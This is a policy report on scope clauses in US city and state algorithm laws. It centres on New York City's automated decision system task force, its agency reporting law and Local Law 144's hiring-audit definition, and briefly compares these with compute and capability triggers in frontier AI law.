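# Who Is Covered? Scope Disputes in City and State Algorithm Laws and What They Teach About Rules for Frontier AI

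## What does a law's scope clause do, and how can it fail?

Laws on algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) regulate software that scores job applicants, sets welfare benefits or assigns pupils to schools. More recently, they have also covered general-purpose AI models. Each of these laws has a scope clause, the definitions and exemptions that determine which systems, uses and organisations it covers. American cities and states have been writing such clauses since 2017. The early ones dealt with automated decision systems (ADS), software that makes decisions about people or helps officials or companies make them. A law's duties don't apply to anyone its scope clause leaves out, so companies, agencies and campaigners have fought over these clauses as hard as over the duties themselves.

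New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" (AEDT) unless an independent auditor has calculated, within the past year, how its results differ by sex and by race or ethnicity. Suppose two companies in Manhattan buy the same program, which scores every résumé from 0 to 100. One invites the forty highest scorers to interview and considers nothing else. The other gives the score a weight of 30 percent, and gives 35 percent each to a work sample and a recruiter's reading of the résumé. Under the city's final rule, as reproduced in the law firm Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (2023), an employer needs an audit if it relies on the score alone, weights it above every other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. The first company therefore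 needs an audit and the second apparently does not, even though the same program scores both companies' applicants, with whatever bias it has.

### Four choices

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, divides scope into what a law regulates, whom it regulates, and where and when it applies. For laws on algorithms, the "what" needs splitting in two, because the two Manhattan companies use the same software differently. The four choices that matter most here are the technology, its role or risk, who carries the duty, and who decides whether the law applies, which this report adds to Schuett's list.

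Drafters can define the covered technology broadly or list specific techniques. New York's first algorithm law, which set up a task force on automated decision systems (ADS) in city agencies, covered "computerized implementations of algorithms" of almost any kind. Local Law 144 lists "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". Schuett would leave the term AI out of scope clauses and base them on the causes of particular risks. These causes might be a technical approach such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as acting on the physical world.

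The role of the software in a decision can matter more than its type. The task force law covered anything that helped to make a decision, while Local Law 144 applies only to hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. When the software is used also matters. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of official questions and answers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the hiring law, an employer does not need an audit to scan a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific position. Other laws use a level of risk instead of the role test, and impose duties only on uses or models that the legislature considers dangerous enough.

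A scope clause must also assign the duty to someone. The task force law applied directly only to city agencies, though *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019) predicted that it would still change industry practice because agencies buy much of their software. Local Law 144 puts the duty on employers and employment agencies, and DCWP states that the vendor is not responsible for the audit. One argument for this is that only the employer controls how much a score counts. The drawback is that the law places no duty on the company that built the tool and presumably knows it best.

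Laws often leave the last choice, who decides whether a system is covered, unstated. A law can require registration, let a regulator designate the systems it covers, or let regulated parties decide for themselves, known as self-classification. New York's hiring law relies on self-classification. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" to determine whether the law covers them.

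### Two kinds of error, and the use of proxies

A scope clause can cover too little or too much. Under-inclusion means that the law leaves out cases it should cover, given its purpose. Overbreadth, or over-inclusion, means that it covers harmless cases. A single definition can do both. Schuett considers definitions of AI as a system able to achieve goals. These cover a program that plays board games but exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because that car fails at its goal.

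Under-inclusion is easy to overlook when the software is ordinary. A law limited to machine learning, for example, would not have covered the Excel formula at issue in an Idaho lawsuit that Richardson (2022) describes in *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems*. The formula cut benefits under Medicaid, the public health programme, by 20 or 30 percent for 3,600 people with developmental and intellectual disabilities, and the court found the cuts unconstitutional.

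Lawmakers could avoid both errors if they could observe risk directly and write it into the statute, but usually they cannot. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that each element of a legal definition should match something observable or documentable, so that courts and authorities can apply it without deep technical expertise. Drafters therefore use proxies, which are easily checked features that they expect to accompany risk. A technique such as machine learning stands in for decisions that are hard to explain or contest. An employer's head count stands in for its reach and means to comply, and a number of arithmetic operations stands in for what an AI model can do.

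The best-documented example of this reasoning is a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule that for decades barred anyone aged 60 or over from piloting commercial flights. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, examined the rule and found an obvious risk that it was too broad, since many pilots in their sixties were fit to fly. The FAA knew this, but replied that ability declines with age in general and that no test could measure it in individual pilots. It apparently also judged that grounding some fit pilots did less harm than an airline crash would. This is a respectable defence of using age as a proxy for ability, but it would weaken if the correlation between the two weakened or somebody invented a good test.

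### Rules and standards

Age 60 is also a rule in the technical legal sense. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is set. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or agency gives a standard its content afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. Kaplow treats complexity as a separate question, since a rule can be a single number or fifty pages of tables.

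In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the legal scholar Colin Diver wrote three versions of a retirement requirement for pilots to show the drawbacks of each. He compared them on transparency (whether the words have a fixed meaning), accessibility (whether people can apply the rule without much effort) and congruence (whether the rule produces the results the policymaker wanted).

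| Version | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may fly after turning 60 | Everyone reads it the same way | Grounds fit pilots and may leave unfit ones flying |
| Nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident | Stays close to the purpose | People will disagree about individual pilots |
| Nobody may fly whose age, experience, eyesight, blood pressure and so on match listed combinations | Objective, and perhaps accurate | Laborious to apply |

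Adding exceptions does not fix the simple version. An exception for pilots who are "reasonably healthy" makes the law vague again, and an exception for those who can lift a certain weight and run five miles in 40 minutes measures the wrong thing.

The better version depends partly on who will apply it. The Administrative Conference approved of a detailed grid for Social Security disability claims, where 1.2 million people applied in 1980 and state agencies made the first decisions. It saw little need for one for chartering national banks, where a central office handled a small number of applications. It also saw more need for clear wording where people have strong motives to break the law and their conduct is scattered and hard to notice. The use of hiring software is scattered and hard to notice, so on this reasoning a hiring law needs a more precise test than a law for the handful of companies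 that train the largest AI models, provided that the regulator of those companies has the expertise to apply a looser one.

Richardson adds that the right breadth depends on what the law is for. A law that sets up an inquiry or an inventory should define ADS broadly, because nobody yet knows what systems agencies are running. Richardson's comprehensive definition lists twenty-five functions, from predicting and ranking to merging and calculating. A law that bans systems or requires audits needs a more precise definition. Richardson's narrow definition covers computation that aids or replaces government decisions, judgments or the carrying out of policy, and that affects opportunities, access, liberties, rights or safety. Both definitions name effects on people and avoid technical vocabulary, which Richardson thinks judges and the public cannot be expected to interpret consistently. The drawback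 is that somebody has to decide, for each system, whether it really has such an effect.

### Six ways a scope clause fails

Sometimes drafters cannot agree on a definition. Richardson notes that New York's task force tried and failed to define an automated decision system (ADS). *What's in a Name*, by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), collects competing definitions from scholars and governments. EPIC holds that a simpler system is not necessarily less harmful or more accurate. Legislators who agree will want a law to cover spreadsheets, which legislators with machine learning in mind will want to leave out.

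*Narrowing* shrinks a law's coverage by changing its definitions during drafting, rulemaking or amendment. For example, the Council required only that a tool "substantially assist or replace" discretion, but DCWP's rule added the comparison of weights that left the second Manhattan company outside the law. Narrowing can be a sound way to fix vague or overly broad wording, but it is a failure when it removes the cases that prompted the law.

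With *unchecked self-classification*, the regulated party decides that the law does not cover it and nobody reviews the decision. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the disclosures that Local Law 144 requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. These figures cannot show how many of the other employers broke the law, because any of them may have used no automated employment decision tool or judged its own tool out of scope. The paper's title refers to this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing disclosure is a violation.

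*Avoidance* means changing a product, process or label so that it falls outside the law while the risk stays the same. An employer that gave the résumé score half the total weight could cut it to 30 percent, show the score to busy recruiters before they read each résumé, and end up interviewing much the same people. The mechanism is automation bias, which Richardson describes as people following a system's recommendation despite signs that it is faulty, especially when they are inexperienced or overworked. A low formal weight is therefore weak evidence that the score has little influence. Richardson also warns that blanket exemptions reward developers for redesigning their products to qualify.

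*Drift* is the growing gap between a fixed legal test and the risk it was meant to track. After Scottish scientists cloned a sheep in the 1990s, American bills restricted or permitted the specific procedures available at the time, while Canada chose broader concepts that could cover later methods. Broad definitions have drawbacks too. Schuett finds that the common definitions of AI cope well with technical change, and some have lasted decades, but they are highly vague and over-inclusive.

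*Overbreadth*, the failure that opponents of these laws raise most readily, is a real problem. A spam filter uses an algorithm to classify email, so the task force law, read literally, might well cover it. Richardson would exempt spam filters because they do not inform government decisions, but would not exempt all accounting software, because some agencies can use it to choose whom to lay off or which services to cut. This careful distinction requires an official to examine how each agency uses its accounting software.

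### The terms of frontier AI law

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. The set of most capable models changes with every release, so statutes include their own definitions.

Most of those definitions rest on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, times the number of pieces of text in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion pieces of text would need about 6 × 10^24 operations. A law with a compute threshold covers a model once its training compute passes a stated number, such as the 10^26 operations in California's 2025 law.

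A capability trigger instead imposes duties once a model can, or may be able to, do something dangerous, such as seriously help somebody build a biological weapon. Developers or regulators need to test for that capability and decide which results trigger the duties.

In Diver's terms, a compute threshold resembles the age-60 rule for pilots, and a capability trigger resembles "unreasonable risk" unless the law also fixes the test and the pass mark. The comparison is imperfect because developers can choose how much compute they use, while pilots can't choose their age.

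### Main laws, 2017 to 2026

- **2017–2018:** The New York City Council passes the ADS task force bill in December 2017. It becomes Local Law 49 in January 2018.
- **2021:** The Council passes Local Law 144 on hiring tools. It takes effect on January 1, 2023, and DCWP begins enforcement on July 5, 2023.
- **2022:** New York City's Local Law 35 requires agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use.
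- **2023:** DCWP adopts its final rule on hiring tools in April. In October President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which sets a compute threshold for reporting; President Trump revokes the order in January 2025.
- **2024:** Colorado enacts SB 24-205 on high-risk AI systems, and the European Union's AI Act enters into force. Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047, California's first frontier AI bill.
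- **2025:** California enacts SB 53 and New York State enacts the RAISE Act, both aimed at frontier developers.
- **2026:** SB 53 takes effect on January 1, as does Illinois's HB 3773 on AI in employment.

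## Why could New York City's task force not settle what an automated decision system was?

The task force met from the summer of 2018 until late 2019 and never agreed on a definition. The law's wording was broad enough to cover a spreadsheet, and members disagreed about how much to narrow it. City officials also declined to give them a list of the systems agencies were using. An early draft of the law would have required the mayor to publish such a list, but the Council dropped that requirement days before the vote.

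### From source code to a task force

On August 24, 2017, James Vacca, who chaired the City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill covering any "algorithm or any other method of automated processing system of data". Agencies that used one to target services, impose penalties or police the city would have had to publish its source code and let members of the public test it. Constituents had been asking Vacca about the outcomes of such systems, and he could not answer them. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson 2019) gives the fullest account of the bill and its aftermath. This "shadow report" is partisan, since many of its contributors belonged to a coalition of civil rights groups and researchers that was lobbying the city.

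At a hearing in October, city officials doubted that agencies could carry out the bill as written. They also worried that publishing code would make the city's systems less secure, and that people would "game" a system once they understood its role in delivering services. Software companies also had reason for concern because, according to Columbia Journalism Review, the bill would have published code they considered proprietary. Most members of the public who spoke supported the bill, some with amendments.

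These objections are strongest against publishing source code. A fraud detection program, for example, loses some of its value if fraudsters can read its rules. The objections are much weaker against publishing a list of systems, and in October and November the drafters moved towards requiring one. One draft required the mayor to list every ADS that agencies used, along with its purpose and the decisions it helped to make. The mayor would also have had to publish a plan for releasing technical information about each system, or explain in detail why the city could not release it. The same draft created a task force to recommend further rules. After more negotiation, the December 7 version kept the task force but dropped all the disclosure requirements.

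The Council passed that version by 47 votes to 0 on December 11, and it became Local Law 49 in January 2018 without Mayor Bill de Blasio's signature. ProPublica's *New York City Moves to Create Accountability for Algorithms* described it as the first measure of its kind in the country. In Government Technology's *Could New York City's AI Transparency Bill Be a Model for the Country*, the legal researcher Julia Powles was disappointed that the law was less ambitious than the original bill. Another expert thought the city could have independent auditors check its software for bias without disclosing the code. Those auditors would still need to know which systems existed.

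### A definition that could take in a spreadsheet

Local Law 49 defined an ADS as a computerized algorithm of almost any kind that serves "to make or assist in making decisions". The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) tested this definition with the example of an employee who enters data into a spreadsheet, adds it up with a formula and looks at the total. The formula is an algorithm because it is a fixed procedure for turning inputs into an output, and the total may help the employee decide something. The definition sets no minimum for how complex the calculation must be or how much it must influence the decision. Under the same literal reading, an internet search could also count.

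Deleting the word "assist" would have excluded the spreadsheet, but it would also have excluded many of the systems that worried the Council. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) describes one that the city's child protection agency, the Administration for Children's Services, has used since 2018. This model estimates which children under investigation are most likely to suffer severe harm. The agency can give an extra quality review to only about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year, and it uses the model's ranking to choose them. The model does not replace anyone's judgement about a family, so a law limited to software that makes decisions by itself would probably not cover it.

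A further definition in Local Law 49 narrowed the scope by requiring an "agency automated decision system" to bear on decisions about "rules, policies or actions implemented that impact the public". That would exclude a spreadsheet for ordering office paper but include one that totals a family's income to decide on a benefit. There is a case for covering the benefits spreadsheet, since an Excel formula harmed Medicaid recipients in Idaho. But officials would still have had to identify the "decision", which the task force found hard because one government action can follow from a sequence of decisions.

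The Council's first question to the task force was which agency systems should be subject to the procedures it would recommend, such as explanations for people affected by a decision, checks for disproportionate impact and ways to address harm. The Council had not asked for a new definition. The task force could have used a broad definition to decide which systems to study, and then applied its criteria to choose which of them the procedures should cover. This would have matched Richardson's later advice that a law setting up an inquiry should define ADS broadly.

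Richardson reports that the task force made the definition an initial priority and spent most of the autumn and winter on it. The three co-chairs were all city officials. The 17 other members came from the police and other agencies, universities, civil rights groups and Tech:NYC, a technology industry association. Some members wanted to keep the law's broad definition because a narrower one might exclude systems that deserved attention. Others thought the broad definition would distract the city from the tools the law was really about and make the recommendations impossible to carry out.

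### The definition from outside

In August 2018 a group of civil rights organisations, public defenders and academics proposed their own definition to the task force. Their letter, the Brennan Center for Justice's *New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force* (2018), defined an automated decision system as any software, system or process "that aims to aid or replace human decision making". Its examples included tools that analyse complex datasets to produce scores, predictions, classifications or recommendations, which agencies use to make decisions that "impact human welfare".

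This wording was hardly narrower than the statute's. "Aid" is as open as "assist", and a "process" could be a checklist on paper. The letter more usefully proposed a procedure for exclusions. Each agency would keep a public archive of the systems it treated as covered and the systems, or whole categories of systems, it excluded, with its reasons. The signatories gave short-lived Excel formulae as an example of what an agency might exclude. Members of the public could challenge any exclusion.

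The coalition revised its text in the 2019 shadow report, dropping "complex" before "datasets" and limiting the Excel example to formulae that do not inform significant policy determinations. Both changes sensibly make coverage depend more on a tool's use than on its sophistication, but somebody still has to judge which determinations are significant. The co-chairs thanked the coalition for its help and, by Richardson's account, did not consult it again.

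### A task force without a list

Task force members from outside government had repeatedly asked which systems the city used. At an April 4, 2019 hearing of the Council's technology committee on the task force's progress, Jeff Thamkittikasem, the task force's chair and the director of the Mayor's Office of Operations, testified that the city did not plan to produce a list of systems for the task force or the public. The co-chairs intended to develop criteria for what counted as an ADS. They admitted that the task force had not agreed on a definition or reviewed a single city system.

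Two members, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, testified against their own task force's leadership. Stoyanovich was a computer scientist at New York University, and Barocas studied fairness in machine learning at Microsoft Research and Cornell. Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019), in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, told the committee that the city had ignored the need for examples until the day before the hearing, when it suggested that it might provide two at an unspecified date. They accepted that privacy and security could justify withholding some information, but argued that members could weigh those concerns only if they knew basic facts about real systems and the specific risk in each case.

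They also said that members had designed "ADS Cards" to gather those facts. These forms asked a system's developers and operators for specific details about it. At the start of 2019 the city had the task force drop the cards, for reasons Stoyanovich and Barocas did not know. The two asked the Council to press the city for examples and, if that failed, to give members legal authority to demand them. Local Law 49 had given members no such power. It also exempted information whose disclosure would break the law, interfere with law enforcement, compromise public safety or reveal proprietary information.

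The city made its case most fully in the task force's final report. Agencies must protect residents' personal information and the security of the city's infrastructure. Private vendors supply some systems, and most members agreed that proprietary restrictions can keep important information from the public. The task force also did not want to overwhelm agencies with new requirements before anyone had tested good practice for them. The statutory definition covered "a potentially unmanageable number of tools and systems", including some that did purely clerical work.

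This is a fair argument against a complete inventory with technical details, but a weak one against naming a dozen important systems. Some were already public knowledge. A week after the hearing, the AI Now Institute published a chart of known systems in New York, compiled from press reports and public documents. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the research group, sat on the task force. The task force eventually worked out a protocol for legal review, and members used it to examine four examples, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments.

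The public forums that spring did not bring the task force closer to agreement. City & State's *Advocates and experts weigh in on ADS task force* reported that expert speakers at the first forum, on April 30, suggested their own definitions and mentioned systems such as bus lane cameras. By the second, on May 30, the co-chairs had published a checklist for determining whether a tool was an ADS under Local Law 49. At that forum, members disagreed about the checklist's contents in front of the audience.

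In the November report the task force acknowledged that it had considered other definitions for many months without reaching consensus. It proposed a set of questions for ranking systems by priority:

- Does the tool use machine learning or personal information?
- How easily can somebody explain how it works?
- How large and how lasting are its possible effects, for example on a person's liberty or finances?
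- Does a member of staff already review its output?

A diagram in the report places high-priority systems at the centre of a larger group of ADS, with a dotted line around the group to mark the uncertainty about where ADS end. Ranking has an advantage over a definition, because agencies can start with the most serious systems while the outer boundary remains vague. But the task force did not say how to weigh the questions against one another. It left that to a central body that did not yet exist, which it called the "Organizational Structure". Some members had wanted a more specific framework, and others feared that details would suggest more certainty than the task force had.

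### Would examples have settled the matter?

The argument over examples had become circular. Critics said the task force could not do its work without examining real systems. Some members replied that reviewing examples was difficult, partly because they could not tell which tools met the definition.

There is a good case for starting with examples, because a word like "assist" acquires limits only when people apply it to cases. Members might have agreed that the child protection model was covered and a payroll spreadsheet was not, then looked for words that separated the two. Without shared examples, one member could picture predictive policing and another a spreadsheet, and they could argue for a long time about the same sentence.

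It is possible to define an ADS without a list of the city's systems. The outside coalition and legislators elsewhere did so, and Local Law 49 itself contained a definition before anybody had made an inventory. The four examples did not produce agreement either, though so few cases, available only after officials had cleared them, were a poor test of whether knowing the systems would help. Stoyanovich and Barocas made a narrower claim, testifying that the task force could not make credible, actionable *recommendations* without some knowledge of the systems they would apply to. The November report supports their claim, since its advice stayed general on the points where agencies would have needed detail.

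The order of the task force's work was probably a bigger obstacle to a definition, because members argued about which systems to cover before they knew what agencies would have to do for those systems. An agency might accept a broad definition if its only duty were to add a line to a public list, but resist the same definition if every system needed an impact assessment. Several members came from agencies that would bear those duties, and the task force worked by consensus. The report links the dispute over breadth to whether the recommendations would be feasible, and it records a similar split over giving the central body enforcement powers. Separate definitions for separate duties might have avoided the problem.

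The city could also have collected examples without a final definition. It could have used the cards that members had already designed to ask each agency for a few systems that plainly qualified and a few that it was unsure about.

### Reporting without a complete inventory

Mayor de Blasio released the task force's report on November 19, 2019, together with Executive Order 50, which created an "algorithms management and policy officer" in the Mayor's Office of Operations. A week later Peter Koo, a former chair of the Council's technology committee, introduced a bill requiring agencies to report their systems every year. The bill became Local Law 35 of 2022.

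State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli, whose office later audited enforcement of the hiring law, examined the results in a 2023 audit. City & State's *State comptroller* reports that the executive order was in effect for 25 months. In that time the city created a framework for reporting algorithmic tools, but no policies on their fair and responsible use and no mechanism for complaints. Mayor Eric Adams then eliminated the officer's post when he merged the city's technology agencies into the Office of Technology and Innovation.

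The audit also showed how systems were left out of the public record. Agencies reported 23 tools to the city for 2020, and the city published 16. The Department of Probation had reported tools that were missing from the published list, and auditors learned that the city had advised that they did not need to be disclosed. The Department of Education never reported Teach to One 360, which uses AI to create personalised lesson plans. Tools in pilot phases could also go undisclosed. The Department of Buildings said it used no AI itself, but it allowed the private inspectors who check building façades to use it. The department did not think it was responsible for overseeing this use, so it kept no record of the inspectors' tools.

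Local Law 35 introduced a new category, the "algorithmic tool". The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation, which collects the reports, divides the legal definition into three criteria, and a tool must meet all of them. It must use machine learning, AI, predictive analytics or a similar method of data analysis. It must make, or help make, decisions about policies and their implementation. And those decisions must materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests.

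The Council thus kept the word "assist" but limited it by technique and by effect, so an employee's sum in a spreadsheet no longer qualifies. The limit on technique may also exclude important systems, though. Idaho's benefits formula would meet the criteria on decisions and public impact, but it is debatable whether it used a method "similar" to machine learning or predictive analytics. An agency that thought it did not could leave the formula off the list.

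The lists have grown since the first report under the law.

| Year covered | Agencies reporting at least one tool | Tools reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 11 | 31 |
| 2023 | 14 | 46 |
| 2024 | 13 | 55 |
| 2025 | 19 | 86 |

For 2025, 58 agencies took part and 39 reported no tools, including the Department of Probation, the Department of Buildings and the Housing Authority. A report of zero is as ambiguous as a missing disclosure under the hiring law, and it may also mean that the agency overlooked a tool. Growth in the number of reported tools is also hard to interpret, because agencies may be using more tools or reporting more of those they already had. The office helps by separating tools first used in 2025 from older ones, but readers can't tell from those dates which tools are still unreported.

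The list also contains entries that seem too trivial for the law. Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026) describes how the Department of Environmental Protection reported using Google's Gemini to generate an image for an app icon, and other offices listed ChatGPT for social media captions. An app icon seems unlikely to materially affect anyone's rights or benefits. The same list includes a model that helps the Administration for Children's Services decide which families to consider for 100 housing vouchers by predicting who is likely to apply for a homeless shelter. Extra entries do little harm beyond making the important ones harder to find, but they suggest that agencies apply the criteria differently, with some reporting nearly everything that uses AI.

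DiNapoli's office issued a follow-up audit dated August 27, 2026. According to Smart Cities Dive, the city had only partially implemented each of the three recommendations from 2023, and auditors still found a lack of consensus on how to define AI. DiNapoli credited the city with progress on oversight but said that it "still does not maintain a complete inventory" of its AI tools, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city relied on agencies to report their own tools, and some of its risk assessments were voluntary. A spokesperson for the Office of Technology and Innovation pointed to the record number of tools in the latest report, though a record number can still be incomplete.

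### The Office of Algorithmic Accountability

By then the Council had already passed three more bills, known together as the GUARD Act, on November 25, 2025. City & State (2025) counted the act as at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's own use of algorithms. The main bill, which passed 48 to 0, creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. According to intro.nyc's summary, *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), the office will analyse agencies' algorithmic tools, assess their risks before agencies deploy them, receive complaints from the public and take corrective action.

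This is close to the central body the task force had in mind in 2019, but with more authority than its members could agree on. It is also more likely than a yearly questionnaire to find unreported systems, because a resident's complaint can reveal a tool that an agency never declared. The summary does not mention a right to challenge an agency's decision that a system is not covered, which the coalition had proposed in 2018.

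The package does not settle the vocabulary either. The main bill, as introduced, took its definition of "algorithmic tool" from the city's administrative code (New York City Council, *Int. No. 199*). A companion bill directs the office to set basic standards for "public-impacting artificial intelligence" (New York City Council, 2025). The remaining bill requires a public list of the AI systems that the office has assessed before deployment (New York City Council, *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives*, 2025). The office can list only the systems it knows agencies are about to deploy, so if it learns of them mainly from the agencies themselves, the list will have the same gaps as the existing reports.

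The city was due to create the office by June 2026. In July, City Hall told City & State that the work was moving ahead and that the budget included six positions. By the end of August it had announced nothing more about the office.

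## How was the hiring law's definition written and narrowed?

DCWP narrowed the definition more than the Council did. In its September 2022 proposal, DCWP introduced the comparison of weights that helps decide whether an employer needs an audit, as its reading of the Council's phrase "substantially assist or replace". It made the test slightly stricter three months later and kept that version in the final rule of April 2023. Business groups had asked for a narrow test, but the public record does not show how much their lobbying influenced DCWP's.

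### From sellers to employers

The Council took up hiring software in February 2020, three months after the task force published its report. The first bill, sponsored by majority leader Laurie Cumbo, mainly regulated sellers. According to Crowell & Moring's law firm alert *NYC Considers Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Hiring* (2020), the bill would have barred developers from selling a hiring tool in the city unless it had undergone a bias audit in the past year. They would also have had to offer buyers a yearly audit at no extra cost. Employers would only have had to tell candidates, within 30 days, that they had used such a tool and what it assessed.

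The bill covered systems "governed by statistical theory", such as linear regression and neural networks, if they automatically filtered candidates in a way that "establishes a preferred candidate or candidates". Coverage depended on what the software did, regardless of how much an employer relied on the result. A vendor could therefore tell before a sale whether the law would cover its product.

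Civil rights groups thought the bill was too narrow. Schwarz (2020), in *Oversight and Regulation of Automated Decision Systems*, testified for the New York Civil Liberties Union that a law regulating sales would miss tools already in use and tools that employers built for themselves, as Amazon had done. Schwarz also wanted the definition to include software that rejects or rates people, as well as software that identifies preferred candidates.

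Twelve organisations made similar criticisms in the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Int. 1894-2020* (2020), a letter to Cumbo. They proposed covering any system that "aims to automate, aid, or replace human decision-making" in employment, close to the wording the civil rights coalition had offered the task force. They also explained that an audit before sale was not enough, because the city's discrimination law compares a tool's effects on the people who actually apply for a particular job, and only employers have that information. They wanted audits to involve both vendors and employers.

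The version the New York City Council passed on November 10, 2021 put the audit duty only on employers and employment agencies. The Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), a trade group that had written to the committee about the original bill, quotes the official summaries. As quoted, they describe the switch from a ban on sales to a condition on use but give no reason for it.

*Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), a study based on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts about the law, offers two explanations for why its duties fall on employers rather than vendors. The first is that most developers are probably based outside New York City, where the city has limited jurisdiction. The second is that employment law usually regulates decisions such as hiring and firing, which employers make. The first is incomplete, because the 2020 bill would have applied to sales in the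 city wherever the vendor was based. The second is stronger, and the twelve organisations' point about applicant data supports it. Neither explains why the Council dropped the vendor's duties altogether.

That choice made audits harder. Vendors often hold the data an auditor needs, and auditors told Groves and colleagues they had to negotiate for it, sometimes against non-disclosure agreements. DCWP eased the problem by letting a vendor arrange an independent audit that several employers can share. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute its data to the shared audit.

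### What the Council wrote in 2021

The new law broadened the list of techniques to include "data analytics," which can describe a lot of software that nobody would call a learning algorithm. But the Council also required that a tool "substantially assist or replace" discretion. Coverage therefore depended on how an employer used the software, and a vendor could no longer tell from its product alone whether the law applied.

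Coverage shrank in other ways too. The 2020 bill extended to "any term, condition or privilege of employment", while the 2021 law applies only to screening people for hiring or promotion, so it leaves out, for example, software that assigns shifts or disciplines staff. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. The original bill's audit would have tested compliance with the city's entire employment discrimination code, including its protections for age and disability, but the enacted law requires tests only for sex and for race or ethnicity.

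To keep out ordinary software, the Council listed examples of tools that the law does not cover, including junk email filters, calculators and spreadsheets. The exclusion applies only to tools that do not "support" discretionary decisions and do not materially affect people, so a spreadsheet that ranks applicants is not clearly exempt. But a tool that supports a decision without *substantially* assisting it still falls outside the main definition, and the Council did not explain how supporting differs from substantially assisting.

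DCWP first described the law in an April 2022 notice about fines. It described covered tools as producing scores or recommendations "used to assist in making employment decisions", leaving out the word "substantially". This was only a summary, but it was much broader than the definition DCWP proposed five months later.

| Text | How the tool must affect the decision | Techniques covered | Who needs the audit |
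|---|---|---|---|
| Bill, February 2020 | Automatically filters candidates and establishes preferred ones | Systems governed by statistical theory, including learning algorithms | Seller |
| Local Law 144, November 2021 | "Substantially assist or replace" discretion | Machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, with no further definition | Employer or employment agency |
| Proposed rule, September 2022 | Sole factor, heaviest criterion, or used to "overrule or modify" other conclusions | A computer helps to identify inputs and their importance, and the model is refined by cross-validation or with training and testing data | Employer or employment agency |
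| Proposed rule, December 2022 | Same as September, but without "or modify" | Same as September | Employer or employment agency |
| Final rule, April 2023 | Same as December | Same as September, but without the condition on refinement | Employer or employment agency |

### The three-part test

Under the final rule, a tool substantially assists or replaces discretion in any of three situations. The first is when the employer relies on the tool's output alone, "with no other factors considered". This can happen at a single stage of hiring, which DCWP made explicit in the final rule by adding a sentence to its résumé-screening example. The employer in that example needs an audit even though it uses the program only early on and people make the final decision.

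Some critics read the draft more narrowly. At DCWP's hearing on January 23, 2023, Andrew Hamilton, a former president of the New York chapter of the National Black MBA Association, said it would require audits only where employers had "completely handed over control of the hiring to computers" (DCWP 2023). He overstated the limit, because a tool can also qualify when an employer considers other factors.

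It does so in the second situation, where the employer uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other. Suppose an employer combines a résumé score with a work sample and an interview:

| Résumé score | Work sample | Interview | Covered by this part of the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 33% | 33% | Yes |
| 33% | 34% | 33% | No |
| One third | One third | One third | No |

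Moving one percentage point of weight from the résumé score to the work sample means the employer no longer meets this part of the test, but it hardly changes the results. An applicant with 40 out of 100 on the résumé score and 80 on everything else totals 66.4 with the first set of weights and 66.8 with the second.

The comparison can also produce odd results across employers. In a letter printed in DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), the research institute Data & Society asked about an algorithm's score that has a weight of 49 percent, and about one that has 20 percent while eight other factors have 10 percent each. On a literal reading, the 20 percent score is covered because it outweighs each of the other factors, but the 49 percent score is not covered if a single interview accounts for the remaining 51 percent. The rule doesn't define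 a "criterion" either, so an employer might change whether a score is covered by counting two interviews as one.

A score can also have more influence than its official weight suggests if it varies more than the other criteria, even if no recruiter defers to it. Suppose résumé scores range from 0 to 100, while nearly all applicants get between 70 and 75 on both the work sample and the interview. If the résumé score counts for 33 percent, the work sample for 34 and the interview for 33, the résumé score can change an applicant's total by up to 33 points, while the other two can each change it by less than two. The résumé score will then determine most of the ranking, although the work sample has the largest official weight.

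Many employers assign no official weights to their hiring criteria, so they have none to compare. Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, told DCWP that very few organisations measure how much a tool's output contributes to a human decision. A recruiter who reads a score beside a résumé and forms an overall impression may be unable to say which mattered more.

The third situation is using the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. The September draft also covered using it to "modify" them. If a recruiter ranks an applicant third, then notices her low score and moves her down to twelfth, the score has clearly modified the recruiter's conclusion. Without "modify" in the definition, the employer can argue that the recruiter reconsidered and nothing was overruled.

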